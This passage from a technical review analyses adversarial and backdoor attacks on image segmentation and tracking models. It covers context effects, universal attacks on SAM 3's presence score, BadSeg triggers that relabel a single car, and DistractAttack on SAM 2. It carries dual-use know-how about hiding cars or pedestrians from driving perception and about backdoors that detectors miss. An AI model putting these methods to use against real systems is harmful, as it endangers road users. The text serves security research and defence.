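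The whole-image attack can use any perturbation available to the other two, so its best result can't be worse than theirs. The attack inside the mask had fewer pixels to change. The partial removals from changing only pixels outside the mask are therefore better evidence for the role of context.

A simple model shows how all three results can arise. Let the network's evidence for an object be

$$s=(1-w)\,u+w\,c,$$

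where $u$ is the evidence from the object's own pixels, $c$ is the evidence from its surroundings and $w$ is the weight of the surroundings. Both $u$ and $c$ equal 1 in the clean image, and the object disappears when $s$ falls below 0. Suppose the budget lets the attacker push either value down to −0.5 but no further.

Changing only the object gives $s=1.5w-0.5$, which is negative when $w$ is below one third. Changing only the surroundings gives $s=1-1.5w$, which is negative when $w$ is above two thirds. Between those values, the attacker has to change both. Real networks aren't this simple, but $w$ could plausibly differ between cyclists, which would explain why the attack inside the mask removed one cyclist completely but not others.

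Wong and colleagues report results for a related task, in which the attack moves one category of object closer or farther and leaves the rest of the scene alone. For a 10 per cent shift, the remaining error was about 1 per cent for vehicles and 6 per cent for people, compared with less than about 0.5 per cent when they shifted the whole scene. They suspect that context explains the difference, since altering one part of the scene also affects others.

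More recent work on depth has gone back to changing the object itself. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected patterns of light onto a real target and refined them by testing each candidate in the actual scene. The attack made parts of objects disappear from the predicted depth.

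### Why wide context exposes untouched objects

The depth study lacks success rates, but Nakka and Salzmann report them for segmentation, using indirect attacks that change only the background to relabel the moving objects. They used 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles fill at least 8 per cent of the picture. All 150 contain cars and 115 contain people.

In the first tests, the attack could change any background pixel. Later tests excluded pixels within a set distance of any moving object. The table shows the percentage of targeted pixels that took the chosen background label. The limits are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

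| Network | All background, limit 0.01 | All background, limit 0.5 | At least 50 pixels away, limit 0.5 | At least 100 pixels away, limit 0.5 | At least 150 pixels away, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 29 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 56 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 79 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 85 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 85 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

Each attack stopped once it had changed 90 per cent of the targeted pixels, so the values of 90 are a ceiling.

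The differences follow from how each network gathers context. FCN, the older fully convolutional network, predicts each label from a limited area. DRN spaces out the inputs to its filters, which widens that area. PSPNet averages features over regions of several sizes and passes the averages to the positions in its final feature map, so a change far from a car can alter the features that determine its label. PSANet and DANet connect every position to every other, with weights that depend on the image.

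FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use a ResNet-50 encoder, so the layers that gather context probably explain most of the gap between them. In the simple model, those layers raise $w$.

Nakka and Salzmann link this pattern to accuracy, saying that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks. But the U-Net they retrained for their supplement is a counterexample. It reached only 33.7 per cent mIoU on clean images, yet the attack changed the predicted labels of 47 per cent of the targeted pixels from at least 150 pixels away. This matches the result for PSANet, which scored 72 per cent on clean images. U-Net also combines information from a wide area, so the use of context explains the results better than accuracy does.

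Attacks from a distance also needed large changes. When the attack could use the whole background, a limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) was enough to change most of the targeted pixels in every network except FCN. At a distance of 100 pixels or more, the largest change averaged between 0.25 and 0.44 for the five networks in the table, or roughly 64 to 112 brightness steps, which people would probably notice.

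To find the most effective places for the noise, a second experiment divided the background into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels, added a penalty that pushed the noise in most blocks towards zero, and kept the blocks where the noise was strongest. With noise limited to 5 per cent of the background, the attack changed the predicted labels of 44 per cent of the targeted pixels in PSANet, 21 per cent in PSPNet and DANet, 4.5 per cent in DRN and 1 per cent in FCN.

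Nakka and Salzmann infer that a small sticker on a wall could make cars and pedestrians disappear. Wong and colleagues ask whether a billboard could do the same. Neither group tested a physical object, and an attacker with a sticker couldn't recompute the noise for every camera image. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* describes tests by Nesti and colleagues in which simulated and real patches lowered accuracy but did not easily corrupt the segmentation models.

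Later studies extend the comparison to transformers. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a 150 × 150 pixel patch in the lower right corner of each image and tried to replace every label in the scene. The output matched the attacker's chosen labels with an mIoU of 74.57 per cent for a model in which every position attends to every other, 29.25 per cent for one with attention limited to local windows, and 5.86 per cent for one without attention.

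Attention seems to matter more than the type of network. The match was 40.42 per cent for a convolutional network with added global attention, but only 9.57 per cent for PoolFormer, which has a transformer's layout and uses simple averaging instead of attention.

In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) trained a visible patch covering about 2 per cent of each Cityscapes image. SegFormer, a transformer, scored 81 per cent mIoU with a random patch and 45 per cent with the trained one. Five of the six convolutional networks lost between 3.5 and 13 points to patches trained against them, but the sixth, BiSeNetV2, fell from 68 to 30 per cent, a larger loss than SegFormer's. Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the damage stays local in convolutional networks, but the BiSeNetV2 result suggests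 that the type of network does not reliably predict how much accuracy a patch removes.

### How context can restore a perturbed object

Context can also make an attack harder. Yuan and colleagues discuss earlier research in which global attention made an image classifier more robust to noise across the whole image. They suggest that when noise corrupts the most informative region, the model can still classify the image correctly from other regions.

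Song and colleagues, who developed SegTrans, argue that segmentation networks correct perturbed objects in this way, and call the effect "tight coupling". To test this, they removed the background from images, and attacks then lowered mIoU more on both Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. This fits their explanation, but objects on blank backgrounds also look unnatural, which alone may make the network easier to fool.

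The partly blanked images that SegTrans uses are meant to stop the context from helping, by making the attack work on many small regions at once. Each image keeps one random square of 32 × 32 pixels in each of 16 cells, and each step uses five such versions. With $m_j$ for the mask of version $j$ and $\mathrm{CE}$ for the cross-entropy against the correct labels $y$, the attack maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(m_j\cdot(x+\delta)),\,y\bigr).$$

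Each version would show about 6 per cent of a 512 × 512 pixel image. A piece of a car would often appear without the road beneath it or the car next to it, so the noise on that piece would have to mislead the network without relying on those surroundings. Larger squares weakened the attack, which Song and colleagues attribute to redundant information.

Across 12 transfer settings with a budget of 8/255, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.55 percentage points more than EBAD, the best earlier method. For perturbations computed on FCN and tested on DeepLabv3+ with Pascal VOC, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 62.6 points, compared with 49.9 for EBAD and 37.9 for PGD.

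Some of the gain may come from stronger noise. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps, but the image-quality scores that Song and colleagues report imply a typical change of about 7.6 steps for SegTrans and 3.3 for EBAD. Stronger noise is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because SegTrans also beat MI-FGSM, an older attack with a typical change of about 6.3 steps, by an average of 9.8 points.

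The same group's next attack, EroSeg, starts with the pixels that are easiest to change. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, say that networks use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to smooth out the effect of a perturbation. Their loss initially includes only correctly labelled pixels to which the network gives a confidence below 0.8. At step $t$, the threshold rises to

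$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t},$$

which is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and above 0.99 after four. The loss also gives foreground pixels more than twice the weight of background pixels, 0.7 against 0.3.

The idea is that mislabelled pixels stop supporting their more stable neighbours, so the damage spreads. But the formula selects pixels by confidence, not position, so the attack spreads inwards from an object's edges only to the extent that confidence is lower there. Song and colleagues also list small foreground objects among the vulnerable areas, so in a street with one large car and several distant ones, the attack would probably start with the distant cars and the outline of the large one.

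On Pascal VOC, EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3 per cent in ten steps and outperformed four earlier attacks at every number of steps tested. The published tests vary the threshold, its growth rate and the foreground weight, but none removes the gradual spread, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from overcoming context and how much from the extra weight on the foreground.

EroSeg was also useful for defence. Models trained on its three-step attacks averaged 30.86 per cent mIoU under attack, compared with 28.65 per cent for models trained with the four earlier methods. The best of those four averaged 29.8 per cent, about one point below EroSeg. With seven-step attacks, EroSeg's lead over the best earlier method was slightly larger.

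Backdoor attacks face a similar obstacle. According to *ConSeg* (2025), relabelling one class as another in the training data disrupts what the model has learned about where objects appear and which ones appear together, which makes the backdoor much less effective. The paper proposes surrounding the victim class with an imitation of the target class's usual context.

### Other instances as part of the context

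Nakka and Salzmann showed that an untouched car can disappear, but their attack changed the background and targeted all moving objects together. SegTrans and EroSeg can change every pixel, and their evaluations use mIoU. None of these experiments perturbs one car in a street and then checks another, so they don't show whether noise on one car can hide a second, or whether the second can help restore the first.

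Only the depth study shows what happened to individual objects of the same kind. In one scene, Wong and colleagues removed several pedestrians but left another standing on the right. In another, they removed a truck and a car on the right but left the cars in the middle of the road. Wide context therefore doesn't force similar objects to disappear together. But the loss protected the objects that remained, so these examples don't show whether they would have remained without that protection.

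The simple model suggests that noise on one car will rarely hide two. Suppose the attacker changes only car 2, and car 2 supplies a share $k$ of the context for car 5. Car 2 disappears if $w$ is below one third, as before. The evidence for car 5 falls to $1-1.5wk$, so car 5 disappears only if $wk$ is above two thirds. If $w$ is the same for both cars, they can't both disappear. With $w=0.5$ and $k=0.25$, car 2 scores 0.25 and car 5 scores 0.81, so neither disappears.

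An attacker may be able to escape this limit in a network with attention, because the weights aren't fixed. Yuan and colleagues explain that a patch can increase the attention that other positions pay to it, which amounts to raising $k$. Other cars may also have more influence than the background that Nakka and Salzmann changed, at least in DANet, which gives more weight to similar features.

Yuan and colleagues' defence limits this effect by capping the weight any position can give to another and randomly ignoring some positions. It reduced the match with the attacker's labels by up to about 20 points in models with global attention. The cap applies to each position separately, so a large car that covers many positions could still considerably influence the cars around it.

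## SAM 3: one decision about presence shared by all instances

In the networks discussed so far, one car can affect another's label only through image features that both labels depend on. SAM 3 adds a more direct link. When a user enters the phrase "car", the model computes a single presence score, which estimates whether the image contains a car and scales the score of every candidate. An attacker who lowers the presence score far enough should remove all the cars from the output, regardless of their number or position. Two attacks published in August and September 2026 include the presence score among their targets.

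### How a phrase becomes a set of masks

SAM 3 encodes the image and the phrase and combines them into features that depend on both. A decoder then uses 200 object queries, learned vectors that each propose one candidate object. For candidate $i$, it outputs a box, a mask and a number $\ell_i$. Another learned vector, the presence token, yields one number $p$ for the whole image. The candidate's final score is

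$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first factor is the candidate's own probability of matching the phrase, assuming that something in the image does. The second is the presence score. SAM 3 keeps candidates with a final score of at least 0.5.

Carion and colleagues separate the two factors because deciding whether an image contains a car takes information from the whole scene, whereas locating one car is a local task. They train the presence score on every pair of image and phrase, including phrases that match nothing in the image. They train the candidates' own probabilities only on images that contain the concept, so the model depends on the presence score to reject absent concepts.

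Suppose car 1 in the five-car street has a probability of 0.95 and the image has a presence score of 0.98. The final score is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, and SAM 3 keeps the car. If an attack lowers only the presence score, to 0.45, the final score falls to 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43, and the car disappears. The other four cars disappear too, because a candidate's own probability is at most 1, so no final score can exceed 0.45.

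A smaller fall in the presence score removes only some of the cars:

| Car | Own probability | Final score, presence 0.98 | Final score, presence 0.60 | Final score, presence 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 3, partly hidden | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 5, far away | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

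At a presence score of 0.60, a car needs a probability of at least 0.83 to stay. Cars 3 and 5 fall short, so coverage is 2/5. The shared score removes every car, regardless of individual probability, only when it drops below 0.5.

A low presence score can also suppress detections in clean images. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, gave SAM 3 the phrase "camouflaged object" for photographs that each contain at least one. In one dataset, the model returned a detection for only 2 per cent of the images, and its output had an IoU of 0.010 with the true objects. When they changed only the presence score, setting it to 1, the IoU rose to 0.469. Their measure ignores anything that scores below 0.5, so many candidates must have had a high enough probability before the change. The wording of the prompt can also affect whether SAM 3 returns a detection. In a dataset of transparent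 objects, it returned one for "glass" in 93 per cent of images and for "see-through object" in 1 per cent.

### Concept F1 and accuracy on clean images

Carion and colleagues score SAM 3 by classification-gated F1, or concept F1 for short:

$$\text{concept F1}=100\times F_1\times \mathrm{MCC}.$$

$F_1$ has the same formula as recognition quality, the part of PQ that counts matched segments. Carion and colleagues compute it only on images that contain the concept and average it over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The second factor, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the model distinguishes images with the concept from images without it. For this factor, a single mask of any quality counts as a detection.

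The score therefore depends on how the hidden objects are spread across images. Suppose two attacks each hide 80 per cent of the objects in a set of images with five objects each. One leaves a single object detected in every image, while the other hides every object in four images out of five and none in the fifth. If the remaining masks are perfect, $F_1$ is one third in both cases. But if the test includes an equal number of images without the concept and the model handles those correctly, the MCC is 1 for the first attack and one third for the second. Concept F1 is therefore 33 for the first and 11 for the second. Publishing $F_1$ and the MCC separately would show which kind of failure had occurred.

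SAM 3 scores 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold, the main benchmark released with the model, compared with an estimated 72.8 for people. On the benchmark's crowded scenes it scores higher, at 61.1, compared with 70.4 for people. However, *Falcon Perception* (2026), which introduces a competing model, notes that SAM 3 cannot produce masks for more than 200 instances because it has a fixed number of queries.

The presence score seems to make SAM 3 miss a few instances. When Carion and colleagues added it to a smaller training run, the MCC rose from 0.77 to 0.82, but $F_1$ fell from 65.4 to 63.4 per cent. In counting tests, where the objects are always present, they fixed the score at 1. An internal version of the model then counted correctly in 94.0 per cent of CountBench images, compared with 89.3 per cent when it used the presence score.

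SAM 3 also misses individual instances when the presence score is high enough to allow detections. *Evaluating Segment Anything Model 3 Against Adversarial Perturbations*, a student project by Sokoloff, Rifat and colleagues at Northeastern University, prompted SAM 3 with "traffic sign" and checked 3,000 annotated signs. The model missed or badly outlined 24.9 per cent of them, but returned no detection in only 2.5 per cent of cases. About nine in ten of the failures therefore occurred in images where other masks, or a poor mask of the same sign, had passed the threshold.

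### Universal Concept Disruption

The August attack, Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), adds the same noise pattern to every image, whatever phrase the user enters. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, computed it by minimising

$$0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,\mathcal L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{dice}}-\mathcal D_{\text{feat}},$$

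averaged over training images and phrases. The four terms work as follows:

- The score loss takes the ten candidates with the highest final scores and penalises each by the amount its score exceeds a set margin.
- The area loss takes the three highest-scoring candidates and penalises the share of the image that their masks cover.
- The Dice loss compares the masks of the three highest-scoring candidates with the three highest-scoring masks from the clean image. Dice overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For each attacked mask, the loss counts only the largest of its three overlaps.
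- The feature term measures how far the image features have moved from their clean values. The minus sign makes the attack increase this distance.

The training set had only 100 images, 50 from LVIS, a dataset with a large vocabulary of object categories, and 50 from SA-Co/Silver, a companion to SA-Co/Gold. Each image came with up to four phrases for objects it contained. The attack made one pass through the set, with two updates per image (200 in total) and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

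Wang, Zhang and Yang then added the pattern to 100 other images from each of five datasets. Mask AP, the average precision of the masks, fell from 59.43 to 18.73. Concept F1, which they could calculate for only two of the datasets, fell from 50.32 to 20.49. A pattern limited to 4/255 lowered mask AP only to 56.73, while one limited to 16/255 lowered it to 5.81. Without further tuning, the 8/255 pattern also cut mask AP on SAM 3.1, a later version, from 45.75 to 13.66.

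### Presence alone was a weak target

The published ablation separates the two factors in the final score:

| Scores attacked | Mask AP | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| Presence score only | 57.34 | 45.03 |
| Candidates' own scores only | 37.45 | 32.33 |
| Both, as in the full attack | 18.73 | 20.49 |

Attacking only the shared presence score lowered mask AP by about two points, although it could in principle have removed every detection from every image. Attacking the candidates' own scores lowered mask AP by 22 points.

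Wang and colleagues don't say whether the two partial versions kept the mask and feature terms. If they did, the presence-only version is surprisingly weak, because the feature term contributed the most in another of the paper's ablations. If they didn't, the partial versions lacked terms that the full attack had, and the table exaggerates the benefit of combining the two scores. Either way, targeting the shared score was not enough for this attack to remove all instances.

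One possible reason is that the pattern lowered the presence score, but not below 0.5 in most images. Average precision depends largely on how the model ranks its candidates. A presence score of 0.60 leaves the ranking within an image unchanged and removes only the candidates that drop below the threshold, such as cars 3 and 5. Wang and colleagues don't publish the presence scores, so this is a guess.

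The combined loss may not put much pressure on the presence score at first either. The derivatives of the final score are

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \ell_i}=s_i\bigl(1-\sigma(\ell_i)\bigr),\qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial p}=s_i\bigl(1-\sigma(p)\bigr).$$

For a candidate with a probability of 0.80 in an image with a presence score of 0.98, the bracketed terms are 0.20 and 0.02, so the candidate's own value gets ten times the gradient of the shared one. Ten such candidates together would have the same effect on $p$ as one has on its own $\ell_i$. The formula doesn't show how far a change in the pixels can move either value.

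Much of UCD's effect probably comes from the image features, which all instances also share. GRAT, an attack designed for the original SAM and models derived from it, has no term for SAM 3's presence score. Adapted to the same test, it left mask AP at 21.76, only three points higher than UCD did. UCD also kept much of its strength when Wang and colleagues shuffled the training phrases among the images so that many no longer matched, leaving mask AP at 27.71.

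As a defence, Wang and colleagues retrained the parts of SAM 3 that score candidates and presence, using clean and attacked images, and left the image encoder unchanged. The original noise pattern still reduced mask AP to 20.84. This also suggests that the damage was not mainly in the presence decision, since retraining that decision should otherwise have repaired more of it.

### Three masks at a time in a scene with ten objects

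At each update, the area and Dice losses act only on the three candidates with the highest current scores, so in a training image with ten cars, the other seven masks contribute nothing to these losses. Other cars can move into the top three once the score loss has lowered the scores of the first three. But shrinking a mask doesn't directly lower its score, so a car whose mask is already useless can stay in the top three.

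The Dice loss is also limited to three clean masks, which is a further weakness. If these belong to cars 1, 2 and 3 and the attack changes the scores until cars 4, 5 and 6 rank highest, the loss compares the masks of cars 4 to 6 with those of cars 1 to 3. The two sets of masks don't overlap, so the loss is practically zero even if SAM 3 segments cars 4, 5 and 6 perfectly. Only the area loss, which has the smallest weight, would still act on those three masks. The score loss can reach all ten cars, provided that no car takes up two of the ten places. In a scene with twenty cars, it would leave out at least half of them at each update.

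These limits apply while the attack is computing the pattern. UCD doesn't tune the pattern to new images, so it doesn't select three candidates when a test photograph contains ten cars. The result on that photograph depends on whether the pattern works on cars in general, and the feature term, which covers the whole image, helps with that. An attacker who optimised the same losses for one crowded photograph would face the limits, and might need to raise the number of candidates to match the scene.

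Wang and colleagues give no results by number of instances, and comparing their datasets doesn't show how that number affects the attack. Under the attack, mask AP fell to 48 per cent of its clean value on LVIS and 28 per cent on OpenImages. Carion and colleagues count an average of 3.5 masks for each phrase that has a match in LVIS, and 2.8 in OpenImages. That difference looks too small to explain the difference in AP, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

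### An attack on text, points and boxes

The September attack, AdvPCS (*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*), targets the presence score more directly. It also uses one noise pattern for all images, but the pattern has to work whether the user enters a phrase, clicks a point or draws a box.

Its global loss is the squared distance between the presence value $p$ and a target of $\log(0.01/0.99)$, or about −4.6. At that target the presence score is 0.01, so no candidate's final score can exceed 0.01. A local loss pushes the candidates' own values $\ell_i$ towards the same target. It appears to apply to every candidate, because the formula doesn't select the top three or ten. A third loss penalises differences between the candidates' probabilities under the three kinds of prompt, which should stop the attack from working on only one kind. For video,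 a fourth loss disturbs the tracker's memory from frame to frame.

The attack also trains on the prompts that are hardest to defeat. A language model rewrites each phrase in several ways, and the attack uses the version that gives the object the highest score. It does the same with three points on the object and with boxes enlarged by 15 or 30 per cent. Boxes were the hardest to attack, so they have five times the weight of the other prompts in the local loss.

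For images, the attack made 15 passes through 1,500 frames from SA-CO, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows mIoU in per cent before and after the attack. The values for point and box prompts are averages across three other video datasets, tested on single frames.

| Model | Text | Point | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 87.5 → 0.1 | 73.8 → 0.4 | 87.6 → 5.4 |
| SAM 3.1 | 72.7 → 0.6 | 46.3 → 1.6 | 85.0 → 15.5 |
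| EfficientSAM3, a compressed version | 75.1 → 11.2 | 49.1 → 34.4 | 67.2 → 55.7 |

The fall from 78.42 to 3.96 per cent mentioned earlier is the average of the three models for text prompts. For SAM 3 alone, mIoU fell from 87.54 to 0.07 per cent, which allows for far fewer surviving instances. One intact small car gives a score of 2.5 per cent in the example street, so every image could still contain one at 3.96 per cent. At 0.07 per cent, fewer than three images in a hundred could, if the score is an average over images.

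This is the strongest sign so far that an attack can remove nearly all the instances that match a phrase, but it doesn't show that the attack worked through the presence score. The ablation removed one component at a time, and removing either the global or the local loss weakened the attack. It didn't test the global loss alone. The paper also reports that, across three older attacks, segmentation got worse as SAM 3's confidence in the object's existence fell, but damage to the image features would lower both segmentation quality and confidence.

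The results for point prompts suggest that the features matter here too. Carion and colleagues fix the presence score at 1 when a user marks a single object in an image, because the user already knows it is there. If the tests kept that setting, a low presence score can't explain why mIoU for points fell to 0.4 per cent.

The length of training may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Both tested UAP-SAM2, an earlier attack on SAM 2's video tracking. In the UCD study, UAP-SAM2 was trained in one short pass through 100 images and left SAM 3 with a mask AP of 56.82, almost the clean value. In the AdvPCS study, it was trained for longer and with a larger budget, matching AdvPCS, and cut SAM 3's mIoU for text prompts in video from 68.48 to 1.18 per cent. The measures differ, but with more training, an attack on the presence score alone might also bring mask AP below 57.34.

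Like the UCD study, the AdvPCS paper doesn't break down its results by the number of instances in an image. Neither paper reports coverage, so it is unclear whether the failures were spread across all images or whether the model still found a few of the objects in some images.

### Noise made for a single image

An attacker who computes new noise for each image has an easier task than one who needs a universal pattern. Sokoloff and colleagues computed per-image noise for 300 traffic signs that SAM 3 had detected correctly. Their loss targeted one sign in each image, to lower the overlap and confidence of its mask. With ordinary PGD, ten steps and a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded against 96.0 per cent of the signs, and with a budget of 2/255 it still succeeded against 91.3 per cent.

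At 8/255, SAM 3 returned no detections in 94.3 per cent of cases. So nearly every successful attack left no matches for "traffic sign" in the output, even though its objective targeted only one sign. A collapse of the presence score would have this effect. But the project doesn't report how many signs each image contained, and in an image with only one sign, suppressing that sign alone would also leave no detections.

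## Attacks meant to affect one instance and spare the rest

An attack that hides one of five cars fails if the attacker wants the street to look empty, but it may be a complete success if the attacker wants to hide only that car. Wong and colleagues had this narrower aim when they removed some pedestrians from a predicted scene without affecting others. In two attacks published in 2026, the attacker also benefits from the objects that stay visible. BadSeg, a backdoor, leaves them correctly labelled so that the model appears to work normally. DistractAttack, which targets video tracking, sends the tracked object's mask to regions that resemble the object.

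### A trigger that marks one car

BadSeg, the attack in *Poisoning the Pixels*, alters the training data. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to chosen objects in some training images and relabels those objects' pixels, for example from "car" to "road". In the instance-level version, cars without the trigger keep their correct labels.

The attacker needs masks only when poisoning the training data, to know which pixels belong to each marked car. Once the model is trained, a sticker on car 4 is enough to target that car, wherever it is in the picture.

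Road and sky have no outlines separating one instance from another, so *Poisoning the Pixels* limits the instance-level attack to countable objects. The attack can turn these into another object or into background. All the road in an image normally forms one region with a single class label, so a trigger on the road can't single out one road among several. An attacker could relabel a patch around the trigger, but the size of the patch would be arbitrary.

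The trigger's position determines which car is affected only because the training labels link the two. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the trigger sits on a wall or the road, and the model relabels every car in the image. With triggers in 15 per cent of the Cityscapes training images, the strongest version relabelled 96 per cent of car pixels when the trigger was within 60 pixels of a car, and 94 per cent when it was 120 to 150 pixels away. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) likewise reports that placement made little difference to a backdoor in SAM 2.

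*BadDet* (2022) distinguishes two attacks on object detectors: a "regional" one that changes the object around the trigger and a "global" one that changes every box in the image. *ConSeg* describes a later backdoor for semantic segmentation that, like the regional attack, affects the object containing the trigger.

It is less clear how reliably a trigger affects only the car it touches. In BadSeg's class-wide attack, which turns cars into road, the model mislabelled 94 per cent of the targeted pixels when the trigger was at the centre of an object and 70 per cent when it was outside the object. When the attack turned cars into people, the rate with the trigger outside the object was 90 per cent. The paper doesn't repeat this test for the instance-level attack, but if that model responded in the same way, a trigger on one car might also change how another is labelled.

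Overlapping objects are harder to target individually. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) points out that a trigger inside one object's box may also lie partly inside a neighbour's. The detector must then learn to ignore one box and keep the other, although both contain part of the trigger. Segmentation labels remove some of the ambiguity by assigning each pixel to a single object, but the network still has to find the marked object's boundary.

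### How well BadSeg selects

BadSeg's evaluation uses three measures from earlier work on segmentation backdoors, including that of Lan and colleagues:

- **Attack success:** the share of the victim's pixels that receive the attacker's label. In the instance-level attack, only the marked cars' pixels count.
- **Preservation:** mIoU over all other pixels in the attacked images.
- **Clean accuracy:** mIoU on images without a trigger.

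The table gives the instance-level results on BDD100K, a driving dataset with varied weather and lighting, in per cent.

| Model | Change | Marked cars | Attack success | Preservation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | car to road | 1 | 90.8 | 64.2 | 64.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | car to road | 3 | 92.5 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | car to road | all | 94.3 | 62.8 | 63.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | car to person | 1 | 89.3 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
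| ConvNeXt-T | car to person | 3 | 91.6 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | car to person | all | 93.5 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| ViT-B | not stated | not stated | 89.3 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| DeiT-S | not stated | not stated | 88.7 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| Swin-T | not stated | not stated | 91.0 | 64.3 | 64.4 |

ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network and the other three are transformers. The paper names Cityscapes as a second dataset but reports only the accuracy of unattacked models on it. It also tests PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with the class-wide attacks but not with the instance-level one.

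Selecting one car instead of all the cars lowered attack success by about four percentage points. Preservation was close to clean accuracy throughout, so the attack did little damage to the rest of the scene overall. But the preservation measure doesn't score the unselected cars separately.

In the street with one car of 9,000 pixels and four of 250 each, suppose the attacker marks one small car but the attack also hides two other small cars. Of the 9,750 unmarked car pixels, 9,250 remain correct, so the IoU for cars falls to 0.95. If every test image is like this one, that lowers an average over 19 classes by only about 0.3 points. The attack has hidden three cars instead of one, but the change in preservation is no larger than the differences between rows in the table. The paper's only direct evidence that unmarked cars survive is a set of example images in which the marked car becomes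 road and the others stay unchanged.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) test backdoors in detectors one object at a time, using a separate copy of the image for each marked object, and check whether the detector still reports the original class. The earlier BadDet attack had a success rate above 99 per cent on COCO, yet the three detectors still reported the original class for 45 to 76 per cent of the marked objects, because a detector can put two boxes with different labels on one object. A semantic segmentation model gives each pixel a single label, so a pixel that counts towards BadSeg's success rate can't also keep its original label, but an instance segmentation model could output both a correct and a false mask for the same car. Dunnett and colleagues measure normal behaviour on clean images, so their scores don't measure the effect on unmarked neighbours either.

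The instance-level attack also worked with fewer poisoned images. Its success rate was 85.3 per cent when 5 per cent of the training images carried triggers, and 92.9 per cent when half did. But it had the lowest success rate of BadSeg's six attacks at all five poisoning rates tested.

### What the defences achieved

The researchers adapted six defences from image classification. Three try to repair the model or its training:

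- **Fine-tuning** continues training on clean images. It cut success against the marked car from 90.8 to 65.1 per cent with 5 per cent of the clean data, and to 51.8 per cent with 10 per cent.
- **Pruning** removes the least active channels in the last layer. Success was still 89.3 per cent after the removal of a tenth of them.
- **Anti-backdoor learning** uses training losses to find suspicious images and retrains without them. Success fell to 82.3 per cent, but clean accuracy also dropped to 56.3 per cent.

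Fine-tuning helped most, but the pixel average doesn't show whether it restored whole cars or only parts of each one.

The other three defences look for triggered images. STRIP, which checks how stable the model's predictions are when noise is added, caught 9 per cent of them. TeCo compares the effects of different image corruptions and caught 21 per cent at its most sensitive setting. Beatrix looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal features and caught 7 per cent. All three were close to guessing in their overall ability to separate triggered images from clean ones.

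The researchers suggest that changing labels in a small area affects whole-image statistics too little to be detected. That may be part of the reason, but Beatrix did no better when applied to cars. It detected 6 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when applied to the class with the largest area, usually road.

### How DistractAttack finds look-alikes

In video, SAM 2 follows an object that the user marks in the first frame. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025) explain in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* that the model keeps that frame and the six most recent ones in memory and compares each new frame with them. It then proposes three masks, predicts how accurate each one is, and outputs the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

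Distractors are a common cause of tracking failure. Videnović and colleagues define a distractor by appearance rather than class, as something that looks like the target. It may be a nearby object or, when the user is tracking only part of an object, a similar part of the same object. They also noticed that, even without an attack, one of the two masks SAM 2 rejects often covers a distractor shortly before SAM 2 loses the target.

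Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, designed DistractAttack to exploit this weakness. The attack runs SAM 2 on the clean and the attacked video in parallel and searches for look-alikes in three ways:

- **Features:** the attack stores average features of the target, $p^+$, and of its background, $p^-$, from reliable clean frames. With $F(u)$ for the feature at position $u$, each position scores $\max\bigl(0,\cos(F(u),p^+)-\cos(F(u),p^-)\bigr)$. High-scoring regions outside the target become candidates.
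- **Rejected masks:** if one of SAM 2's rejected masks covers a separate region outside the target, that region becomes a candidate.
- **Attention:** in the attacked video, the attack looks for regions outside the target where the mask decoder's attention is unusually strong. Attention begins to spread before the mask visibly fails.

If the target is a car, another car would be a likely candidate, because cars in one scene tend to have similar features. But the search never checks classes, and a candidate needn't be a whole object. The attack stores up to ten candidates and merges new ones with similar stored ones, so regions that keep reappearing gain influence.

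### Three objectives and one mask

The attack minimises the sum of three losses, with equal weights.

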